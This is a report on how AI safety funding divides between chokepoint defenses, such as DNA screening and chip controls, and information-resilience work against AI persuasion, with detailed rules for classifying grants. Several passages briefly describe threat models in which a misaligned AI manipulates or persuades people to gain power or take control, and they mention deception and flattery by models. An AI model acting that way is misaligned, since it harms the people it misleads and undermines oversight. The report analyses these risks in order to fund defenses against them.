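# How AI safety and security money divides between chokepoint defenses and information resilience

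## The two kinds of defense and why their budgets are compared

Foundations, governments and AI companies spend money to reduce the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, meaning mass death or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. Some of the money pays for research on the AI systems themselves, and some pays for two broad kinds of defense in the outside world. A chokepoint defense sits at a narrow point that a harmful act must pass through, such as an order for synthetic DNA. Information resilience is the capacity of people, media and institutions to form accurate beliefs despite manipulation. The two budgets are worth comparing because an AI system, or a person using one, might do the worst damage through persuasion, and a check on DNA orders has no effect on persuasion until someone places an order.

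### Three routes to catastrophe

The danger can come from a person who uses a capable model as a tool, such as a terrorist or a head of government, or from a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Either way, causing harm requires some means of affecting the world. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes weapons development, cyber-offense and persuasion in a single category for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

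Most of the worry about weapons is about biological ones. A person who wants to start an epidemic has to choose a pathogen, get hold of its genetic material, grow it and release it, and an AI model might help plan each step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is hard to judge how much the practical difficulty of laboratory work still holds people back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) roughly estimates that developing a new virus costs $100,000, while creating a vaccine against it costs more than $1 billion. A misaligned AI would face the same steps as a person, but because it has no body, it would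 also need automated equipment, a laboratory that fills orders, or a human helper.

A cyberattack also proceeds in stages. The attacker picks a target, finds a flaw in its software, writes code to exploit the flaw, maintains access, and then steals or destroys something. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's November 2025 report that an attacker used the developer's models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an intrusion. To be catastrophic, an attack would have to do more than steal data, such as shut down power or water across a country. Stuxnet, malware from 2010, is the standard example of code that breaks machines. It reportedly put 1,000 centrifuges out of service at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

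In the persuasion route, an AI system gains power mainly by manipulating, persuading or recruiting people. An official signs an order or an engineer hands over a password because the system, or whoever controls it, has convinced them. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that people would have every reason to trust a powerful AI, unlike a slick salesman, and that the danger would be that they fail to notice when a particular thing it tells them is off. This argument is speculative, and the firmer evidence concerns smaller effects. Bengio and colleagues find that, in experiments, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content, though real-world manipulation with AI was not yet widespread when they wrote.

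These routes overlap. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, treats influence over people as a weak link in other chains of events, such as copying a model's parameters from its developer's servers. A defense against persuasion might therefore stop a theft. Controls on DNA sales can also stop an attack that began with persuasion, because a laboratory worker recruited by an AI still has to buy the DNA, and the supplier can refuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that arguments about a sudden AI takeover, the most extreme scenario, typically omit the physical pathway. Dividing the danger by route therefore involves some guessing.

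### What a chokepoint defense stops

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for dangerous uses. Before shipping genetic material to a laboratory, a company that screens compares the requested sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and its staff ask who the buyer is and what the material is for. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company doesn't ship the order. A would-be attacker may still have excellent instructions from a chatbot but lacks the material to follow them. Screening fails if the buyer finds a supplier that doesn't screen. It may also fail if the sequence is too new to match anything in the database. This is a real concern because specialized biological design tools could make it possible to design novel pathogens, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

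Cyber hardening means finding and fixing weaknesses in software and networks before attackers use them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that hunts for software flaws and found a critical memory error in a widely used database engine. Errors of that type can let an outsider take control of a computer. Once the engine's maintainers fix the code and its users install the fix, no attacker can use that error against them. But each fix removes only one weakness, and attackers can use the same AI skills to look for others. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more.

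Compute governance means controlling or monitoring the advanced chips and data centers that AI needs. In the simplest example, a government refuses an export license for chips bound for a foreign data center, and the data center's operator cannot train or run as large a model. The chokepoint is narrow because few organizations can afford to develop a leading system from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Chip controls come too late for a model whose parameters are already public, since nobody can recall it. They also have a wider reach than a DNA check, because denying a regime chips limits its propaganda models as well as its hacking models.

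### What information resilience covers

Information resilience work is more diffuse than chokepoint defense, and its terms are less settled. Local journalism is a good example. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the British think tank Demos, describes the 2024 riots that followed an act of violence in Southport, England. In her account, official information came late, and fabricated stories about the attacker's identity filled the gap. A trusted local newsroom with a reporter at the scene might have filled it with accurate reporting.

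Epistemic security is work to protect a society's ability to produce, share and judge reliable information ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). In September 2025, for example, Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security convened 30 experts to map four imagined crises and look for where intervention would help most. In one, a British bank run, hostile states wore down confidence with exaggerated reports, then small but real thefts from accounts seemed to confirm the rumors. Writers do not use the term consistently. The report on that exercise, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), uses it to mean that ability itself rather than the work of protecting it. *Epistemic security*, from GFMD, a network of media-support organizations, separates it from information integrity, which concerns the quality of content rather than the stability of the whole system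 by which people come to know things.

Counter-influence work is narrower and consists of detecting, exposing or disrupting organized campaigns of covert persuasion. Bengio and colleagues quote an AI developer that caught a set of accounts trying to use its models to write content for a covert influence operation. When ordinary people pass along a rumor in good faith, investigators have no network to expose, which is one reason to pay for resilience as well.

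### Why persuasion offers few narrow points

A DNA supplier can consult a list of dangerous sequences, but no such list exists for sentences. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, notes that there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, since a speaker can mislead by choosing among true facts. This also makes filters hard to build. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a model to be truthful requires defining truth, and that such training can reward subtler deception. Restrictions on manipulation will probably also limit teaching, emotional support and ordinary commerce. Labels on AI-generated content have not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and people who know AI well are deceived about as often as everyone else.

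Persuasion also needs no scarce material. It can reach someone through a private chat, a news feed or a friend whom the AI has convinced, and closing one channel leaves the others open. Seger had come to a related view years earlier while studying pandemics and other crises. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger et al., 2020) argues against treating epistemic threats as separate problems with a narrow fix for each, because the threats interact and the fixes have side effects.

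There are three partial exceptions, and each leaks.

Model behavior is one chokepoint, because a small number of developers make the most capable systems. They can train those systems not to manipulate people, or forbid customers to use them for manipulation. This defense works best against human misuse. It is less reliable against a misaligned model, because the training of such a model did not work as intended. Users can also remove the safeguards from a model whose parameters are public.

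Account creation is another chokepoint. A campaign that pretends to be ten thousand citizens needs ten thousand accounts, so a platform can make this harder by requiring evidence that a real person is behind each one. That requirement offers no protection from an assistant that people knowingly consult every day because they find it useful.

The last point is platform distribution. Recommendation systems choose much of what people read, and the companies that run them can decline to spread a suspicious campaign. This doesn't help if the company itself is the persuader, and it doesn't cover conversations with chatbots, which never enter the feed. Whether spending at these three points counts as chokepoint defense or resilience depends on the sorting rules.

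### Where the worry comes from

In October 2020, Seger and her colleagues published their report on whether a democracy could still act together when attention was scarce, groups had closed themselves off and sources were hard to judge. The report drew on workshops about hypothetical crises, and AI takeover was not its subject.

About five weeks later, it became the subject of *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), which listed six kinds of tool, including software that analyzes audiences, feeds that select news, chatbots, and coaches that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Some already existed in weak form. Daniel Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and improving defenses, but he worried that even a modest decline in collective reasoning would make a society slower to notice and solve the problems of AI safety. He gave 5 percent credence to the possibility that this might matter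 more than alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals. He also doubted that anyone could do much about it. Plenty of people were already raising the alarm about filter bubbles, he noted, so the field might not be very neglected, a doubt that bears directly on any claim that it is underfunded.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) proposes three tests of how persuasive an AI is. In the most demanding, a person who knows that an AI may be lying talks with it for as long as they like, and has an even chance of coming away trusting it above other sources for the next few days. The two milder tests involve a companion that influences opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would, and an assistant that people allow to filter their news. Barnes gave a 15 percent chance that AI would meet the demanding test in time to matter, at least a year before AI capable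 of long-range strategic planning, and a 30 percent chance for each of the milder ones, but called the numbers "very made-up".

Barnes gave reasons to expect AI persuasion to be powerful and reasons to doubt it, and both remain plausible. Persuasion is easy to train because feedback is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid testers. On the other hand, evolution should have left people fairly hard to manipulate, and political canvassing seemed to have little or no effect. She thought human persuasion was limited mainly by the time one person can spend talking to another, a limit AI removes. Companion apps now have tens of millions of users, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the audience she imagined exists, but its size does not show that anyone can steer its opinions. Barnes judged the threat much smaller than standard alignment failure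 but still worth working on if the work was tractable, and she expected that protecting people from manipulative systems would require progress in alignment.

Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (2024), published by the research organization Forethought, turns the worry into a list of things to fund. They include AI tools that flag dishonest conversational tactics, institutions that use AI to investigate hard questions in public, and laws against bad persuasion, such as requiring political campaigns to cite sources for their chatbots' claims. Finnveden's case extends beyond defense because he thinks most of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from people who will underestimate it, so better judgment would reduce that risk whatever route it takes. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) argues for priority on the different ground that the level of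 epistemic security a society needs to handle its crises is rising, so a society can fall short even if its information environment gets no worse.

### Two questions about the money

Someone who asks whether persuasion defenses get too little money is asking two questions, and they need different evidence.

Counting how the money divides is awkward, partly because governments secure networks and support public media for reasons that have nothing to do with AI catastrophe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists misuse, threats to information integrity and failures of critical systems among the risks already causing tangible harm, while the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Spending on the present harms may also protect against catastrophe. The categories overlap too. Cybersecurity is one of the seven priority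 areas that Seger names for epistemic security, so the same grant could be counted in both categories.

Whether that division is wrong depends on the marginal return, the risk removed by the next dollar spent on each defense. If persuasion carries a tenth of the risk and receives a hundredth of the money, that suggests it is underfunded, but the next dollar might still do more good at a DNA supplier, where someone knows what to check. The marginal return on information resilience could be low because there are few narrow points to defend. It could also be high if so few people have tried that cheap, useful work remains undone.

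## Sorting spending into categories before counting it

Counting the two budgets requires five decisions, each of which can make information resilience look better or worse funded. In order, they are which motives count, which side each item belongs on, whether to count promises or payments, where to count money that passes through several funders, and which year and currency to use. An analyst who makes these decisions after seeing the totals can bias the result without meaning to, so it is safer to write the rules down first.

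### Choose the narrow or the wide count

A narrow count includes only money given because of catastrophic risk from AI, while a wide count includes all spending on the same kinds of defense, whatever the motive. A bank that patches its servers to stop thieves is doing cyber hardening, and a foundation that keeps a small-town newspaper open is supporting information resilience, but neither is doing so because of that risk. Ordinary corporate cybersecurity and general support for journalism therefore belong only in the wide count.

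Both counts mislead. The narrow one leaves out defenses that would work just as well against an attacker with an AI model, since a server patch works the same regardless of who paid for it. The wide one includes spending that would do little in a catastrophe, such as the newspaper's sports desk. The worst mistake is to use the narrow count for one category and the wide count for the other. Defense against AI persuasion looks underfunded if an analyst compares the few grants for it with everything that companies spend on network security, and well funded if the analyst compares all public broadcasting with a handful of AI-motivated grants for DNA screening.

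Motive can be hard to establish. Many people who fund synthesis screening worry about engineered pandemics in general, with or without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recommends SecureDNA, which offers free screening, and treats AI as making an existing concern more urgent. A strict reader would exclude grants made for that reason from the narrow count, which would remove much of the chokepoint spending. It is more workable to count a grant if AI catastrophe is one of the funder's reasons, even if it isn't the main one. The same rule then has to apply to journalism grants.

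### Put each item on one side or on neither

Most items are easy to categorize. Synthesis screening, cyber hardening and compute governance are chokepoint defenses, while epistemic security and counter-influence work belong under information resilience.

Shared safety spending reduces risk by every route, so it counts as neither chokepoint defense nor information resilience. Alignment research is the clearest example, because an aligned model would not hack, build weapons or manipulate people on its own initiative. Model evaluation usually belongs here too. METR, a nonprofit, tests new models for dangerous capabilities, and a worrying result could lead a developer to hold back a model, preventing whatever kind of harm it might have done. An evaluation that tests only whether a model can manipulate people belongs under information resilience. Shared spending is so large that counting it under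 either heading would largely determine the split.

Protective equipment and clean indoor air are part of biosecurity, but they are not chokepoint defenses, because they work after someone has released a pathogen and have to reach people wherever they are. Mowshowitz describes one group, Blueprint Biosecurity, that works on better protective gear and on far-UVC, ultraviolet light meant to disinfect the air while people are in the room. This spending belongs in its own category, since counting it as chokepoint defense would overstate that budget and make spending against persuasion look smaller by comparison. A reader who wants to compare the whole biological route with the persuasion route would need to add it back.

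This report counts defenses at the few chokepoints for persuasion (model behavior, account creation and platform distribution) as information resilience, because the comparison is meant to show whether defenses against persuasion get enough money. An analyst who sorted only by whether a defense sits at a chokepoint would count some of the biggest companies' work against manipulation as chokepoint defense, and then find that information resilience was underfunded.

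Forecasting sites and AI reasoning tools are harder to categorize because they improve judgment without opposing any manipulator. Good forecasts may make a minister harder to fool, but the minister would want them even if there were no propaganda. Counting these tools as information resilience can make that budget several times larger, while excluding them leaves out work that might help a lot.

Other groups work in both categories. CivAI is a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI's capabilities and dangers through live software demonstrations. Its fundraising profile, *CivAI*, lists more than 100 briefings on subjects including cyber risks, deepfakes, fraud against the elderly, elections and biological risks. A general-support grant pays for all of them, and an outsider can't tell how the group divides the money. The analyst can leave such a grant out of a minimum figure and count all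 of it in a maximum, which avoids guessing at the split.

### Separate promises from payments

A commitment is money that a funder has promised or approved, and a disbursement is money it has paid out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much the two can differ. The fund supports work on humanity's long-term survival, and the investor Jaan Tallinn financed that year's round. Of the $34.33 million announced, recipients had received only $6.15 million, as advances. Another $9.71 million depended on recipients raising money from other donors, and nearly all of the rest was still on its way.

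Counting only the money paid by that point gives a misleading comparison. SecureDNA, a DNA screening project, was due $1.5 million, including an $80,000 advance. The Open Memetics Institute, a small group concerned with manipulation in online networks, was due $100,000, all of it as an advance. If both advances had gone out by then, the institute had received more money than SecureDNA.

The lag can involve much larger sums. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders from a grantmaking platform, cites a September 2026 news report that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million. A comparison can use commitments, which better reflect what funders consider important, or disbursements, which better reflect what defenders can spend now, as long as it uses the same measure for both sides. Conditional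 pledges should have a separate column because the funder pays nothing if the other donors don't contribute.

### Count each dollar once

Many funders give to other funders. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, awarded the training organization BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot has made grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them in 2026, so adding the two figures may count up to $9.15 million twice. Similarly, the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of a new joint scheme called Lightcone Commons, and that money could appear in the records of both.

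Manifund warns that its table contains repeats of this kind but expects them to make little difference to the overall picture. That is reasonable for a field whose largest funder gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but a single repeated grant could greatly change the total for a category as small as information resilience.

We can avoid double counting by counting money at the last funder before it reaches the people who do the work, and subtracting it from every earlier funder's total. The last funder's records are also the most likely to show what the money paid for. A foundation may record a large grant as training or general support even though the recipient passes part of it to a project on deepfakes. Counting that part at the foundation would misclassify it as shared spending.

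Legal arrangements can also cause double counting. SecureBio, a separate grantee, formally receives a $1.5 million grant on SecureDNA's behalf. One database may list the grant under SecureDNA and another under SecureBio, and anyone who merges the two without checking will count it twice, as $3 million for DNA screening.

### Fix the year and the currency

A grant can belong to more than one year. For example, some recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had until September 30, 2026 to raise the outside money they needed. Multi-year pledges are even harder to assign to a year. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. The analyst should spread such a pledge over its term, convert it at each year's average exchange rate, and show the range if the term is uncertain.

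The choice of year can also favor one side, because funders sometimes concentrate on a subject for a single round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records a separate 2024 round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are controls built into AI chips to limit or verify their use. Counting only the fund's 2025 round misses this money and understates funding for compute governance.

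Funders also revise old figures. According to Manifund, the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Every figure therefore needs a retrieval date.

### Trying the rules on one fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round totaled about $34.2 million and is small enough to check by hand. An independent analyst sorted it by cause, using the recipients' websites to assign each organization to one or two areas. The minimum for each area counts only grants to organizations that clearly work mainly or entirely on it. The maximum adds the full grant to every other organization that has the area as one of its two. By this method, AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, and biosecurity received between $2.3 million and $2.9 million.

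The biosecurity minimum equals the combined grants to SecureDNA and SecureBio. The maximum is $625,000 higher, which matches the combined grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Panoplia Laboratories. The midpoint gives each area half of every doubtful grant, so the midpoints add up to the fund's total. The maximums add up to $36.7 million, more than the fund awarded, because each doubtful grant appears in two of them.

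Only about $2.5 million, or 7 percent of the money, was doubtful in this sense, so the AI figure is accurate to within about 4 percent. But the breakdown has no category for information resilience, and its AI category mixes alignment research with chip policy and public education. Anyone who wants a figure for information resilience has to add it up from the list of grants.

The clearest candidate for information resilience spending is the Open Memetics Institute, which hopes to make hostile interference in a network visible to the network's members. The Manifund project that planned the institute, *building tooling to map how ideas spread*, aimed to detect five covert influence operations as they happened. That is counter-influence work, so the grant belongs in the minimum estimate for information resilience.

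The other candidates count only toward the maximum. The AI & Democracy Foundation wants trustworthy democratic processes for major decisions about AI. Its founder used to work on protecting the information ecosystem, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Aviv Ovadya*, but a founder's earlier work is a poor basis for classifying a current grant. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Plurality Institute* describes a network that studies human cooperation at scale. This research might help a society resist manipulation, but that isn't its aim. CivAI is included in the maximum because of its briefings on deepfakes and elections. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporting on AI, the Center for Humane Technology criticizes technology that exploits its users' attention, and Metaculus runs a forecasting site.

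Only SecureDNA certainly belongs on the chokepoint side. Mowshowitz, one of the people who recommended grants in this round, calls SecureBio a related effort. He also singles out the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for their work on chips, and says that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience covers biological as well as AI risk. All four received general support, so their grants count only toward the maximum for chokepoint spending.

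| Side | In the minimum | Added in the maximum | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint defense | SecureDNA, $1.50M | Foundation for American Innovation, $0.78M; SecureBio, $0.75M; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, $0.57M; Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $0.57M | $1.5M to $4.2M |
| Information resilience | Open Memetics Institute, $0.10M | Tarbell Center, $0.78M; Metaculus, $0.75M; CivAI, $0.60M; Center for Humane Technology, $0.47M; AI & Democracy Foundation, $0.20M; Plurality Institute, $0.10M | $0.1M to $3.0M |

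These figures are commitments. Removing the matching pledges would lower the chokepoint maximum by about $0.3 million and the information maximum by $0.2 million. Even using both maximums, almost four-fifths of the round falls outside the comparison, and most of that is shared safety spending.

Someone who wanted to show that information resilience was neglected could compare its minimum with the chokepoint maximum and report that chokepoint defense received 42 times as much. Comparing the information resilience maximum with the chokepoint minimum would instead show information resilience receiving twice as much as chokepoint defense. Both comparisons use the same grants but apply a strict rule to one category and a loose rule to the other.

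With the strict rule on both sides, chokepoint defense leads by 15 to 1, but the information resilience side consists of a single $100,000 grant. The loose rule gives 1.4 to 1, and reclassifying one more doubtful grant could reverse it. The AI Futures Project received $2.0 million, mainly to forecast the course of AI. It counts here as shared research on the danger itself, but an analyst who treated all forecasting as information resilience would put that side ahead. Counting the $1.0 million grant to the RAND Corporation's Technology and Security Policy Center as chokepoint defense would then narrowly restore the chokepoint lead. The list supports the conclusion that grants aimed squarely at manipulation were rare in this round. The total for information resilience in the looser sense depends mostly on how the analyst classifies the doubtful grants.

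## What philanthropic funders spend

### Coefficient Giving's totals

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and helping new organizations start. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants, which it reports separately, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by early September 2026.

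Biosecurity therefore received 18 or 19 cents for every AI dollar in both 2024 and 2025. The announcement has no line for information resilience.

The 2026 total is a projection. In March, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might put their time into starting organizations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, the organization expected to nearly triple its AI giving. A ratio based on 2025 figures may therefore already be badly out of date, but the 2026 figures depend partly on grants that haven't been made yet.

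The largest AI grants that Coefficient Giving names are all shared safety spending. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory known for its work on controlling AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The four grants total at least $308 million. Epoch's data, like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, count as shared research on the danger.

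Much of the biosecurity money may not be chokepoint spending either. Berger's letter describes a plan with four parts: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings and infrastructure that limit the spread of disease, detection systems that work without knowing which pathogen to look for, and rapid medical countermeasures. All four belong in the separate category for protection after a release, and none is synthesis screening. The biosecurity total may still include some screening grants. Without a breakdown, a cautious estimate of chokepoint spending in 2025 counts none of the $65 million in the minimum and all of it in the maximum.

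### Why the grants database gives different totals

Coefficient Giving's published grants add up to a different total. According to Manifund, the list for Coefficient's main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, has 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025. The list for a second fund, for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, has 43 grants worth $85.0 million. Manifund adds the two and reports $409 million. The three totals for the year ($324 million, $351 million and $409 million) differ partly because the $351 million covers a set of activities, while the other two cover whole funds. The $409 million also includes the second fund, whose remit is wider than AI.

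The database is much further behind for 2026. Its lists for the two funds show 88 grants worth $286.9 million, which is less than the organization says it committed in August. The Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman grants, together worth at least $240 million, are missing. Staff also publish some grants months late under their original dates, so a year's total can keep growing long after the year ends.

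Investments in companies create another gap. In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it keeps no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, to keep its funding of AI policy free of financial interest. Instead, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation says Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. If one of those companies makes DNA screening software, a database could record the investment as a malaria grant.

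Some of the money comes from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from these donors in 2025, across all its causes. They may list the same grants in their own reports.

### Compute governance, AI security and epistemics

The three smaller categories that matter most for the comparison are compute governance, AI security and epistemics, the field's name for work on how people reason and come to know things. Coefficient Giving's headline totals don't list any of them separately. According to Berger's letter, technical AI safety received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million a year earlier. If the letter and the September announcement use the same definitions, about $194 million remained for security and fieldbuilding. The figures don't show how much of that went to, for example, protecting model parameters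 from theft and how much to training courses.

A keyword search of the database doesn't give a reliable total. Searching for "security" returns too many grants, because the organization often calls the whole field "AI safety and security", while searching for "epistemics" misses relevant ones. For example, Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*, an entry in an outside copy of the records, shows a $356,000 grant from May 2025 for research on generating forecasting questions automatically, but the description mentions only forecasting, not epistemics. To get a reliable total, someone would have to read the descriptions one at a time, and Longterm Wiki lists 2,625 grants from this funder.

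Compute governance is eligible for funding from Coefficient Giving, which lists it in a call for AI governance proposals alongside model evaluations and technical security standards. The call does not show how much the funder has spent on compute governance.

Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute between $2 million and $10 million for controls built into AI chips, according to its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* explains that hardware is a scarce and critical input for AI, and that a chip can enforce rules about its own use, much as an iPhone restricts which apps its owner can install. Such a chip might not work for buyers excluded by export rules, or might help one country verify that another is keeping an agreement. The money would pay for designs, prototypes and secure enclosures, and for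 people who try to break them. All of this is compute governance, so it belongs in the chokepoint minimum, although the amount is what Longview planned to spend, not a record of awards.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving also had a program close to information resilience, which it scaled back in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* invited applications for AI tools that would improve forecasting and reasoning, with a deadline of February 6, 2026. The organization planned to award about $8 million to $10 million in total and expected a typical project to receive between $100,000 and $1 million.

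The forecasting half of the call sought AI systems that estimate the probability of events where judgment matters more than statistics, such as the effects of an untested technology. The other half, on sound reasoning, was closer to a defense against manipulation. One tool it described, a fact tracer, follows a claim back through its sources to the origin. A reader could use one to learn that a dozen articles all repeat a single anonymous post.

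The call also covered tests of AI models. Researchers might measure whether a model can spot false statements in a text written to mislead, or whether rewording a question changes its answer. Coefficient's staff expected companies to fix glaring factual errors without outside help, because those errors drive customers away. They did not expect the same for mild flattery, since users tend to like it. Lukas Finnveden, who published a list of fundable projects against AI persuasion in 2024, contributed to the text of the call.

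Even at full size, the program would have spent only part of its money on deception. The staff were more confident about forecasting than about sound reasoning, and expected to fund more forecasting projects. If projects in the two halves had cost about the same, sound reasoning would have received less than $5 million. The staff also expected only a minority of projects to directly address catastrophic risks.

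On February 25, 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which ran the program. It promised to keep evaluating applications but expected to fund fewer projects than planned. Coefficient lists the fund as inactive since March 30. By an informal count, the fund made $15.9 million in grants in 2025, so its closure affected more money than the call involved.

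Neither notice gives a reason. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by an outside critic, estimates that effective altruist donors, who try to do the most good per dollar, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without tangible results. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which had received tens of millions of dollars in grants, replied that its work had informed important decisions but that much of the evidence was confidential. He also admitted real uncertainty about its future impact. Neither speaks for Coefficient, so their exchange does not explain the closure. Nor is the closure evidence that Coefficient had studied defenses against manipulation and found them ineffective.

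Several other funders could still support this kind of work:

- Coefficient says it continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. A tool for sound reasoning would presumably have to compete there with alignment research.
- A funding notice from a University of Washington research center, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), describes a call that still covered AI for epistemics and forecasting in March 2026. That call pays for programs and events, such as fellowships and conferences.
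- EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 and includes forecasting among the fields it supports. Manifund reports typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and about $0.9 million in seed money. The fund had published no grants by November 1.
- Lightcone Commons, the joint scheme that began in 2026, has agreed to grant $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a prediction market, according to the recipient.

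Together these do not fully replace the closed fund, which was the only one with a standing responsibility for this area. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on what it can fund. A discussion at QURI, a small research group that built estimation software and is now moving into maintenance mode, gives an applicant's view. According to the discussion, most funders in QURI's circle now concentrate on technical AI safety or biological risk, and the two that had taken an interest in its kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and then Coefficient's Forecasting Fund, both closed fairly quickly.

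### The OpenAI Foundation's choice of areas

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its spending is separate from the company's. In March 2026, its board chair, Bret Taylor, announced three initial areas for a program called AI resilience in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*: AI's impact on children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. In June, the program's head, Wojciech Zaremba, added a fourth area in *Resilience in the age of AI*, cyber-resilience, which is a chokepoint defense.

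None of the program's four areas is specifically information resilience, despite the program's name. Cyber-resilience counts as cyber hardening, because Zaremba wants to help important institutions that can't afford up-to-date defenses. In the biological work, making dangerous materials and equipment harder to obtain is chokepoint defense, but respirators, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures are not. Model safety counts as shared spending, even though it includes work on whether models are truthful.

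The foundation's work on young people comes closest to the persuasion route. The foundation wants independent research on how AI affects human connection, learning and development. Such research could show whether a companion chatbot changes a teenager's opinions, but the stated aim is to guide families, schools and product designers. It therefore counts only toward the maximum for information resilience, if at all. Manipulation is not on the program's first list, but it could be added later, since Zaremba says the program will expand to other areas over time.

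In June the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and promised to share them soon. According to Manifund, it had not published the list as of November 1, 2026. Without the recipients and amounts, outsiders can't tell how much goes to biology or to cyber-resilience, or whether any project on manipulation received a grant.

The foundation's larger figures can't be used instead because they include other work. It expected to invest at least $1 billion over a year, but that total includes life sciences, work on jobs and the economy, and community programs. Its $25 billion long-term pledge covers both AI resilience and curing diseases, with no published split or schedule. Manifund cites a press report that the $1 billion goal counts approved grant agreements, not cash paid, and that approvals had passed $750 million by late September. Manifund estimates the foundation's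 AI safety giving in 2026 at $250 million.

### Other funders concerned with catastrophic risk

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, so much of the money it reports also counts as those donors' giving. Manifund puts Longview's AI safety giving at $60 million in 2025 and $200 million in 2026, but the 2026 figure is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. With rare exceptions such as its call for chip controls, Longview publishes little about how the money divides. It says that its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in nine months but doesn't give a total for chips, security or public reasoning.

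Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, plans to give up to $100 million this year. Its AI work focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced systems. It also funds work it calls "reason and democracy", which might include a good deal of information resilience. Manifund doesn't list an amount for that work, and the $100 million also has to cover animal welfare. Macroscopic's individual grants go as high as $15 million, so one large grant for public reasoning could exceed the total Coefficient had planned for its closed call. Macroscopic's minimum spending on information resilience is zero, but that is not a reliable estimate of the actual amount.

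The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants in its main 2026 round, nearly double the 2025 figure of about $34 million. It had expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million. Most of the excess came from Freedom, one of the round's three tracks, which reached $31.22 million after the fund had estimated $2 million to $4 million. The round's total is about $1.4 million lower than first announced, and the fund warns that details may change again.

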